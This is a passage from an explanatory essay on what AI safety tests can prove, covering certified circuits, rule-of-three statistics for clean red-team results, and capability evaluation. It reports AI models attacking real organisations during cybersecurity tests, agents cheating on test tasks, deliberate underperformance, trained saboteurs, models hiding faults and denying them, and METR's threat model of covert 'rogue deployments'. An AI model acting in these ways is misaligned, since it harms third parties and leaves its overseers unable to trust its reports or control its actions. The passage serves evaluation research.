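The mean+diff trick addresses the problem that made interval arithmetic too loose for x − x². Suppose we want the smallest value of f + g, where f = y, g = −y, and y lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but minimising f and g separately gives 0 + (−10) = −10. The trick moves the part that depends on y from one term into the other before minimising, so the y terms cancel. It helps only if the researcher knows which variable matters most in each term.

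The last proof in the table concerns the direct path, which carries the final number of the input past the attention head. This path has little effect on the real models. The proof approximates it by a simple pattern and puts a crude limit on the remainder. That limit is so loose that the remainder could overturn almost every answer, so the proof can guarantee only about 57 of the 16.8 million. A better way of bounding the remainder raised the proved accuracy to 0.633 with about the same amount of computation.

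Every bound in the table is true of the same models, so a low bound does not refute the explanation behind it. The explanation may be wrong, or the method may be too loose. But among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds for models that fitted the explanation more closely.

Unexplained noise weakens the provable limit so much because worst-case estimates multiply. The attention scores depend on a product of four matrices. In one model, the researchers removed the main patterns from each matrix and multiplied what was left. The entries in any row of the result differed by less than 1.85. But a short proof tries to avoid multiplying the matrices, because that takes a lot of computation. Using only a quick measure of each matrix's size, the best limit the researchers could prove for this difference was 2,732.

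That limit allows for the possibility that each matrix amplifies exactly the errors it receives from the one before. This is very unlikely, because the leftovers look like random noise, but a proof has to rule it out, and the researchers had no short argument that did. Methods that required more computation lowered the limit to 5.67. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable explanation of why errors don't build up across a network's layers. If so, the problem will be worse in larger models.

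Ordinary ablation gives a much more favorable result. When the researchers set to zero the part of the attention scores that depends on the order of the numbers, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. This is good evidence that the part hardly matters to accuracy, but it comes from a single replacement value.

### Circuits with certificates

Hadad and colleagues apply neural network verification to circuits. They join the full network to a copy that contains only the circuit, and give both the same input. They then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every input in a region. To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and remove one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can certify the circuit that remains.

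The researchers compared this with a search that checks agreement only on sampled inputs. Each circuit was for a batch of three images, and the region included every image within a small distance of one of them. A circuit counts as robust if it stays within the tolerance throughout the region.

| Task | Components in network | Average size, sampled circuits | Sampled circuits that are robust | Average size, certified circuits |
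|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |

All the certified circuits are robust, as the method guarantees, and they are only slightly larger than those found by sampling. The comparison is somewhat biased toward certification, because the sampling method checked only the three images themselves. Trying more points around each image would probably have exposed some of the circuits that aren't robust.

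These certificates show that the parts suffice when everything else is fixed at zero. A second kind of certificate allows the components outside the circuit to take any combination of values they could take on some input in a region, which comes much closer to showing that nothing else matters. In the example with two subcircuits, C₁ passes if C₂ is fixed at 0. If C₂ can also be 1, the network may output 1 when C₁ outputs 0, so the certificate fails and C₂ must be in the circuit. Between 33 and 63 percent of the circuits that Hadad and colleagues found with zero or mean ablation passed this stricter test, depending on the task and method.

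The researchers can also bound how small a circuit could be. They certify both kinds of robustness at once, under conditions that ensure adding a component never breaks a working circuit. (This fails in the ⊕ example, where v₁ alone works but v₁ and v₂ together do not.) They then look for small sets of components whose removal breaks the full network. Every working circuit must contain at least one component from each of these sets, so the size of the smallest selection that does this is a lower bound on circuit size. Some of the circuits they found on handwritten digits matched this bound, which proves that no smaller circuit would work.

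A certified circuit tends to err by being too large, because a component stays in whenever the verifier cannot prove that it can be removed. Circuits get larger when the proof must cover a wider range of inputs. For handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by 0.01 gave circuits of about 16 of the network's 31 neurons, and allowing a change of 0.05 gave about 29. A circuit that close to the full network explains little, since the whole network is always a faithful circuit of itself.

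The networks are tiny. The largest has half as many components, at the level of detail used here, as GPT-2 small has attention heads. Finding a certified circuit in that network took about 50 minutes on average, while finding a circuit by sampling took a quarter of a second. Each certificate covers only three photographs and their close neighbours.

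## How much a clean test result proves

Large language models are too big for certificates like these, so developers mostly test them. A tester sends the model a set of prompts, and a judge (a person or another model) decides whether each answer is harmful. If the judge finds no harmful answers, the result is clean.

The answers in a clean sample are an inner bound on what the model can do, so they don't rule out any other behavior, including failure. If the prompts are a random sample, though, a clean result limits how often the model fails. For example, a model that failed on half of all prompts would almost never get through several hundred without a failure.

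### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the model fails on a randomly drawn prompt. If the n trials are independent, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rate at which this chance drops to 5 percent satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A model with a failure rate above 3/n would produce a clean result in n tests less than 5 percent of the time, so the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this approximation, the "rule of three", to doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero.

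AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model fails on none of them, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57 percent, or about one failure in 174 prompts. The 95 percent means that, whatever the true rate, testers who use this method will set the bound too low at most 5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that this model's rate is below 0.57 percent, because that probability also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

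Much rarer failures can still matter. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often models with various true failure rates would pass tests of various sizes:

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
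| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. A model that fails once in 10,000 prompts would pass a 520-prompt test 95 percent of the time. If people sent it a million similar prompts a day, it would fail on about 100 of them.

### How far a clean result should shift an opinion

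A clean result can also help someone choose between two hypotheses. Suppose the model's failure rate is either b, which would be unacceptable, or a lower rate a, which would be acceptable. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability under b divided by its probability under a. For n clean trials it is

((1 − b)/(1 − a))ⁿ.

Multiplying the prior odds that the rate is b by this ratio gives the odds after the test. Kaur usually sets a at half of b, because a 50 percent reduction is the improvement safety reports most often claim. With b at 1 percent and 520 prompts, the ratio is 0.07, so someone who began with even odds should end at about 14 to 1 in favour of the acceptable rate. With b at 0.1 percent, the ratio is 0.77, and they should end at only 1.3 to 1.

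For small rates the ratio is close to e^(−n(b − a)), so reducing it to a threshold τ takes about ln(1/τ)/(b − a) prompts. Halving the odds of the bad rate takes 138 prompts if that rate is 1 in 100, and 138,629 if it is 1 in 100,000. Kaur assumes a tester could run at most 100,000 independent trials. With that many trials, a clean result can't halve the odds of a bad rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular kind of harm is this rare, since nobody has good figures for the most dangerous kinds.

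The choice of a affects this limit only modestly. Even if the alternative is a model that never fails (a = 0), the limit drops only by half.

Comparing the failure rates of two models takes more prompts than putting an upper bound on the failure rate of one. Kaur estimates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

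### One failure against none

Finding one failure might seem bound to be stronger evidence than finding none, but Kaur shows that this depends on the rates in question. With exactly one failure in n trials, the likelihood ratio is

(b/a) × ((1 − b)/(1 − a))ⁿ⁻¹.

The failure contributes the first factor, which counts against the model, and the clean trials contribute the second, which counts in its favour. With 520 prompts and a at half of b, the odds should shift as follows:

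| Bad rate b | After no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 times towards a | 6.8 times towards a |
| 1 in 200 | 3.7 times towards a | 1.8 times towards a |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 times towards a | 1.5 times towards b |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 times towards a | 1.9 times towards b |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.003 times towards a | 2.0 times towards b |

In the top row, even a single failure is evidence that the model is acceptable, because a bad model would fail about five times and an acceptable one two or three times. At 1 in 10,000, either model would probably produce a clean result, so a clean result is only weak evidence that the model is acceptable. A single failure at that rate is nearly twice as likely from the bad model.

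A clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when b is about ln 2/n, which is 1 in 750 for this test. At about twice that rate, 1 in 375, a single failure is no evidence either way, and at higher rates it is evidence that the model is safe. A clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when b is between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. Kaur's finding that a clean result can be the stronger evidence is correct, but at most of the rates where it applies, both results are evidence of safety.

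All of this assumes that an acceptable model may sometimes fail. One reproducible failure refutes the claim that a model can never produce a certain output, however many clean results came before.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

How small the likelihood ratio needs to be depends on the cost of each error. Suppose that releasing a bad model costs L times as much as needlessly delaying an acceptable one. If the odds of the bad rate were O before the test and the result has likelihood ratio Λ, releasing the model has the lower expected cost when

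L × O × Λ ≤ 1, that is, when Λ ≤ 1/(L × O).

The right-hand side is the threshold τ. Someone who starts with even odds and considers a miss 100 times as serious as a false alarm needs a ratio of 0.01. If a is half of b, reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts for a bad rate b of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000.

The formula still leaves a lot to judgement. Someone who starts at 100 to 1 in favour of the acceptable rate has a threshold of 1 and needs no test. A developer and a regulator with different prior beliefs could therefore agree on the costs and the data but disagree about the release. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) recommends stating such beliefs openly. It says it is "better to be candid than conservative" because deliberately cautious upper bounds can backfire in later calculations.

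*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes how combining several upper bounds can give an overly cautious result. Suppose harm requires two independent safeguards to fail, and each has passed all 520 of its tests. Multiplying the 95 percent upper bounds on their failure rates gives a joint bound of 33 in a million. But if both rates were at their bounds, the chance of two clean results would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400, so the joint bound is much more cautious than 95 percent confidence requires.

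### Related prompts

The formulas above assume that the trials are independent. But test designers often write many prompts from one template or collect several answers to each prompt, and a model that responds safely in one of these trials will probably respond safely in the related ones too.

Survey statisticians measure the lost information with the design effect, which Leslie Kish described in 1965. For groups of m trials with a correlation of ρ within each group, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective sample size. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention people by name, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. If a safety test with the same structure found no failures, the rule of three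 would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.74 percent using the effective sample size, compared with 0.13 percent using all 2,400 trials.

The correction can be large for ordinary scores too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such error bars widen by a factor of the square root of the design effect. The rule of three's bound is proportional to 1/n, so it is multiplied by the whole design effect, which in the example above is 5.9 instead of 2.4.

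A clean result also makes the correction harder to calculate. A sample without failures cannot show how failures cluster, so the correlation has to be estimated from other data, such as tests of earlier models. Miller's formulas give a standard error of zero when every trial has the same score, so they cannot be used here. Kaur adds that using the effective sample size in the exact formula is only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model of the dependence itself.

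Even when a test finds failures, the failure rate depends on whether prompts or answers are counted. Kaur cites a 2023 report by the AI developer Anthropic on its model Claude 2, which gave a harmful answer to 4 of 328 prompts. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. But the testers collected five answers to each prompt, and the report doesn't give the total number of harmful answers, so readers can't work out the rate per answer.

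### Rare answers to a single prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one later. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When the models always picked the most likely next word, Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful answer to 0.3 percent of the requests and Llama-3.1-8B to 1.6 percent. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, Olmo gave at least one harmful answer to 17.9 percent of the requests and Llama to 74.0 percent.

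Some of that increase could be false alarms by the automated judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63 percent of the requests even if the model were perfectly safe.

These 3.13 million answers per model are far more than Kaur's budget of 100,000 trials, but they cover only 313 requests. Generating them is also slow, so Angell and colleagues propose importance sampling, which alters the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the change. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model counts as a thousandth of a failure. The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

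Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, also steer the model towards harmful answers, then add up the probabilities that the original model assigns to the ones they find. If the judge is right about those answers, the total is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, because any they missed could only add to it. A random sample with no harmful answers gives a lower bound of zero.

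Neither method guarantees an upper bound. If the altered model rarely produces some kinds of harmful answer, the result can easily be too low.

### Test prompts and real prompts

The rule of three bounds the failure rate on prompts from the same source as the test. Suppose a model fails on only one kind of prompt, which makes up almost none of the test prompts and almost all of the real ones. It will probably pass the test and then fail nearly every time in use. Kaur uses this example to show that a clean test gives no bound for real use without an assumption about how the test prompts relate to the real ones.

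Kaur also compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar suite with 9,089 real questions that people had asked chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions, which shows that the suites don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those. Angell and colleagues found that even small, innocent changes in wording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

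In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found such attacks in six, about 1 in 23,500. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so they were hardly independent.

Anthropic wrote in September that the tests should have had no internet access, and that its audits before release had given no warning of such serious misbehaviour. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. In a simulated replica of that situation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The 1 in 23,500 figure covers several models and many tasks, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but a low average can hide situations where a model usually fails. The count of six incidents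 was also too low, because the first search had missed some transcripts, and a later one found another incident.

### Adaptive testers and positive controls

Red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, usually adapt each prompt to the model's last answer. Because the prompts aren't independent, Kaur counts a campaign of a hundred prompts as one trial. A second trial requires a different person or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

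One clean campaign can still be strong evidence. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign finds a failure in a bad model, and q₀ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable model. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). In Kaur's illustration, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, so the ratio is 1/9. A fixed test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a bad rate of 1 in 1,000. A clean result is much weaker evidence when the campaign breaks nearly every model, good or bad. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, the ratio is 2/3, and five clean campaigns together provide less evidence than one with q₀ at 0.1.

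These rates are often unknown. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. An automated judge flagged a few runs, but human reviewers concluded that these were false alarms. The researchers had trouble tuning the judge because they had no confirmed sabotage for it to find. They call the result "initial evidence" and warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

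A positive control is a model known to have the fault, and running the test on it gives an estimate of q₁. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and gave them to an auditor along with two benign ones. The auditor, a researcher working with an automated agent, classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summary and scores revealed only one saboteur, because evidence against the other two got lost among thousands of transcripts.

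Three successes out of three are encouraging, but by the reasoning behind the rule of three, we can only be 95 percent confident that q₁ is at least 0.05^(1/3), or 37 percent. With two benign models cleared out of two, q₀ could still be as high as 78 percent at the same confidence level. The saboteurs also made no attempt to hide, and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test would be harder to catch.

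A larger set of controls gave lower detection rates. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden faults, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent that could only chat with the models included the right fault in its ten guesses in 35.5 percent of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0 percent. Every model had a fault, so the experiment could not measure a false-alarm rate.

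Repeating such an audit may add little, because some faults are much harder to find than others. The chat-only agent found one fault in 60 of 64 runs and another in 17 of 64. Suppose an agent always finds half of all faults and never finds the other half. Its average detection rate is 50 percent, but if its first audit of a model finds nothing, nine more audits of that model add no evidence.

Positive controls also catch tests that aren't working at all. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) describes an audit of whether later parts of a text can affect how a model processes earlier parts. The researchers planted faults in each model and accepted a clean verdict only if the audit found the planted faults. Without this check, they would have published three false clean verdicts on models that had not loaded properly.

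### The attacker who looks for the worst input

The main objection to these calculations is that they bound the average failure rate, while an attacker looks for the worst case. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always makes a model fail and the rest never do. The model will probably pass a 520-prompt test, but an attacker who finds one of the bad prompts will succeed every time. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the rule of three implies a 95 percent chance of at least one success in 30,000 attempts.

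The objection is much weaker for accidents, because ordinary users are not searching for prompts that cause harm. The average rate is the relevant one for them, as long as the test prompts resemble theirs.

For attacks, testers can sample attackers instead of prompts. If 30 red-teamers, drawn at random from some group and working independently, all fail, then with 95 percent confidence at most 9.5 percent of that group would succeed with the same time and tools. This bound accounts for the attackers' ability to search, but it assumes that they work separately. In practice, the others can copy any working prompt that one of them publishes.

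## Capability evaluations: lower bounds used as upper bounds

The tests described so far measure how often a model misbehaves. A capability evaluation tests whether the model could do something dangerous, such as breaking into a well-protected computer network, if somebody tried hard to make it. Testers give the model tasks that resemble the dangerous activity and do what they can to help it succeed. This effort, called elicitation, can include better prompts, tools, computing power and extra training.

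Each task a model completes shows that it can do that task, so its score is a lower bound on its abilities. But a developer who wants to release a model usually needs an upper bound, to show that the model can't cause some particular harm. The usual evidence is a set of tasks that the model failed.

### The inability argument

An inability argument concludes that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a harm. In its simplest form it runs as follows:

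1. The model failed the test tasks.
2. The testers' elicitation was at least as good as a misuser's would be.
3. The test tasks are no harder than causing the real harm.
4. Therefore the model lacks the capability to cause the harm.

Suppose a single scale can measure both ability and difficulty. Let A be the ability that the testers bring out and M the ability that a misuser would bring out. Let T be the difficulty of the tasks and H the difficulty of the harm. The premises then form a chain:

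M ≤ A < T ≤ H.

The test establishes only the middle link, A < T. The other two links are assumptions, and without them the failed tasks set no upper bound on what a misuser could do. Even with them, the conclusion applies only to misusers who are no better at elicitation than the testers.

Passing a task shows that a model can cause a harm only if the task is at least as hard as causing the harm. A claim that the model can't cause the harm needs the opposite condition, because failing a task can support that claim only if the task is no harder than causing the harm. A single task can therefore support either conclusion, depending on the result, only if it is exactly as hard as causing the harm.

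METR's *Progress Report* (2026) contains a real inability claim. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI agents, studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in early 2026. It concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. METR had found the agents much weaker at tasks that needed stealth, strategic judgement or an understanding of adversaries. It expected the claim to become outdated quickly, with more robust rogue deployments becoming much more plausible within months.

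### Failures with other causes

A model can fail a task it is able to do, and one reason is chance. METR runs each task in its main test suite six times, and a model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all six attempts 53 percent of the time. The rule of three applies here, as it does to any test that records zero events.

An agent can also fail because of an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, give examples such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out) or a fragile button on a web page. They asked an AI agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. The agent succeeded, but a person had to step in once because it had forgotten where some login details were. An automated test would probably have recorded a failure, but someone misusing the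 agent would have helped it.

Models also refuse tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's model Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help with hacking in one set of attempts. A model that could complete every task in a hacking test but refused that share of them would score 8.5 percent. The score would mostly reflect its refusals, which someone trying to misuse the model might find a way around, rather than its hacking ability.

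A model can also fail because of its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its testers guard against this by choosing a scaffold using a small separate set of tasks, fixing failures unrelated to ability, and checking afterwards whether the model had enough tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). These precautions make a recorded failure better evidence that the model lacks the ability, but they can only remove obstacles that testers notice.

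### The elicitation gap

The difference between what a test brings out and what better elicitation could bring out is called the elicitation gap. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much of it comes from small token budgets. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with much larger budgets than usual:

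| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
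| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied widely between models. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to fewer than one and a half extra problems solved. The evidence on hacking is a bigger problem for inability arguments, because AISI had already run ten models on 71 hacking exercises, and all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

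Newer models usually did better with large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore underestimate a new model's ability more than an old one's, and make progress look slower than it is.

McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit another answer after a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when they didn't. The relevant figure depends on the harm. A hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but someone following instructions for a dangerous experiment may not be able to check them easily.

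The researchers deliberately kept their methods simple and describe the results as a lower bound on what such methods can elicit. Tuning the scaffold to one task might produce better results. The small gains on HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro are also specific to these methods, so they don't prove that the models had reached their limits.

However, a developer's testers may well elicit more of a closely guarded model's capabilities than most criminals could. The developer can switch off the model's safeguards, retrain it and spend heavily on computing power. Someone misusing the model through a website cannot switch off the safeguards or retrain it, and has to pay for every token.

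The reply is much weaker if the model's weights are public or stolen, because a misuser can then retrain it too. Misusers also have more time. METR had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its September 2026 evaluation, while a released model may be in use for years, and people will find better ways to use it in that time.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game in which AISI and its partners tested whether auditors could deal with this. Some models had been trained to hide their abilities and others were honest. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored every sandbagging model's full performance. But it also raised the scores of some honest models, so auditors who treated a higher score as a sign of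 sandbagging raised false alarms. Even with this method, the auditors classified only two of the five models correctly.

For an inability argument, restoring a model's performance matters more than working out whether it was hiding anything, so a tester can use the score after training. If training raises an honest model's score, the increase could wrongly suggest that the model had been hiding ability. The higher score is still evidence of what the model can do, since a misuser who could train the model might get the same improvement.

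The researchers tested the method on models they had trained directly to underperform, so it may not work as well on a model that deliberately underperforms without such training. The method also needs a correct demonstration of the task being tested. Demonstrations of other tasks, on which the models were not underperforming, failed to restore performance. For a harm that nobody has yet caused, testers may have no suitable demonstration.

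### Tasks that are harder than the harm

Many tests require the model to do everything alone, but someone misusing it could do the difficult steps themselves or pick an easier target. OpenAI reports that agents taking one of its hacking tests broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face. They did so without Astra, OpenAI's most capable hacking model. A model that fails a test on a heavily protected network may still be able to harm an ordinary organisation.

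The comparison also assumes that difficulty has a single scale. METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A failure on one task therefore doesn't rule out success on another that takes people just as long.

Proxy tasks are meant to solve this problem. The tester chooses a step that is easier than causing the harm but necessary for every way of causing it. If the model can't complete that step, it can't cause the harm. For example, a model that can't exploit a software flaw when told exactly where it is seems unlikely to find and exploit an unknown one. But the model might still get into a network by tricking an employee into revealing a password. Failure on the proxy task supports an inability argument only if no such alternative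 exists, and showing this requires knowledge of the harm that testing the model can't provide.

### Scores that are too high

Some errors exaggerate what a model can do. They seldom weaken an inability argument, because a model that fails with an unfair advantage would probably fail without it. They can, however, make a harmless model look dangerous.

A test score can overstate a model's ability if the model saw the problems or their solutions in training, which is called contamination. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0 percent on the new version, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze. Contamination may not explain the whole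 drop, because the recent flaws could also be harder to exploit. During the new test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. It can't have memorised these, so they are stronger evidence of its ability than the perfect score on the original test.

METR also found that agents had hacked the test or otherwise cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. Its reviewers now look for such runs and correct the scores. But if they record a cheating run as a failure, the score may understate the agent's ability, because the agent might have been able to do the task honestly.

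Test tasks are also often tidier than real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check, and the agents it tests do worse on messier tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

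Simulated networks may also lack defenders, which matters a lot when a model is good at breaking in but poor at staying hidden. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular found that Astra succeeded in 100 percent of its single-skill tests of finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, the two models scored 52 and 51 percent. A test without defenders would measure the improvement in finding and exploiting flaws but would not test evasion.

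### Safety margins

Developers can allow for missed ability by setting the alarm level below the level of real danger. Suppose better elicitation could add at most g to a model's score, and further progress at most d before the next test. A score of S then rules out reaching the danger level H if

S + g + d < H.

This turns a lower bound into an upper bound, but it requires g and d. Both must come from outside the test, as must the limit on how steeply f could rise between samples.

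METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a 2025 OpenAI model, used a margin of this kind. METR tried to bound the capabilities OpenAI might reach over the next six months, partly by extending the trend in its "time horizon" measurements. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. The model is usually much faster than the expert, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

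Cotra writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. With a doubling time of seven months, six months of progress multiplies the horizon by 1.8. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, and at that rate six months of progress would multiply the horizon by 2.8.

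Events in early 2026 show how such a margin can fail. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later, the trend would have predicted about 6.4 hours with the slower doubling time and 7.7 with the faster one, but METR estimated about 12. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of 24 hours. By March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative.

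### How saturation removes the upper limit

The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could already do most of the tasks in METR's suite, so there were few failures from which to estimate an upper limit.

METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. A simple version gives the probability of success on a task of length t as

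p(t) = 1/(1 + t/h),

where h is the horizon. At t = h the probability is one half. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are five that take 16 hours each, and a model passes all of them. The chance of this is about 31 percent if h is 60 hours and 88 percent if h is 600. The result is therefore less than three times as likely with the much longer horizon, which is weak evidence for telling the two apart. An even longer horizon would fit slightly better still. The lower limit on h is meaningful, but nothing in the results can provide an upper one.

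Adding long tasks tightens the upper limit for a while. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This cut the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. Less than a month later, METR added Opus 4.6 to the chart, with an upper limit 5.5 times its estimate. New long tasks are also slow to make. Having two experts attempt each of 30 new 40-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours of their time.

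The choice of statistical method matters more as failures become rarer. METR reported in March 2026 that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. In May it added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite.

The human times that define the scale are also uncertain. METR averages only the times of people who completed a task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent but hardly changes the doubling time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the usual figures are far too high as a guide to real work. It finds that, at an 80 percent success rate, horizons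 extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those implied by OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. Both could be right, because the first is about how long the test tasks take people and the second is about how well those tasks represent real ones.

By June, METR's hardest tasks no longer provided an upper limit. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of them and was "not able to upper-bound" the model's capabilities. METR still considered the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because it had sometimes misread subtle instructions, had made poor choices in an open-ended research task, and seemed to be roughly on trend.

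METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 in September relied mainly on information from Anthropic, the model's developer, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. This kind of access can reveal weaknesses that a short outside test would miss, but the upper limit on the model's capabilities then depends on how fully and candidly the developer shares information.

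The latest evaluations separate tasks with verifiable answers from those that need judgement. In November, METR called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain. METR published its newest results later that month in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

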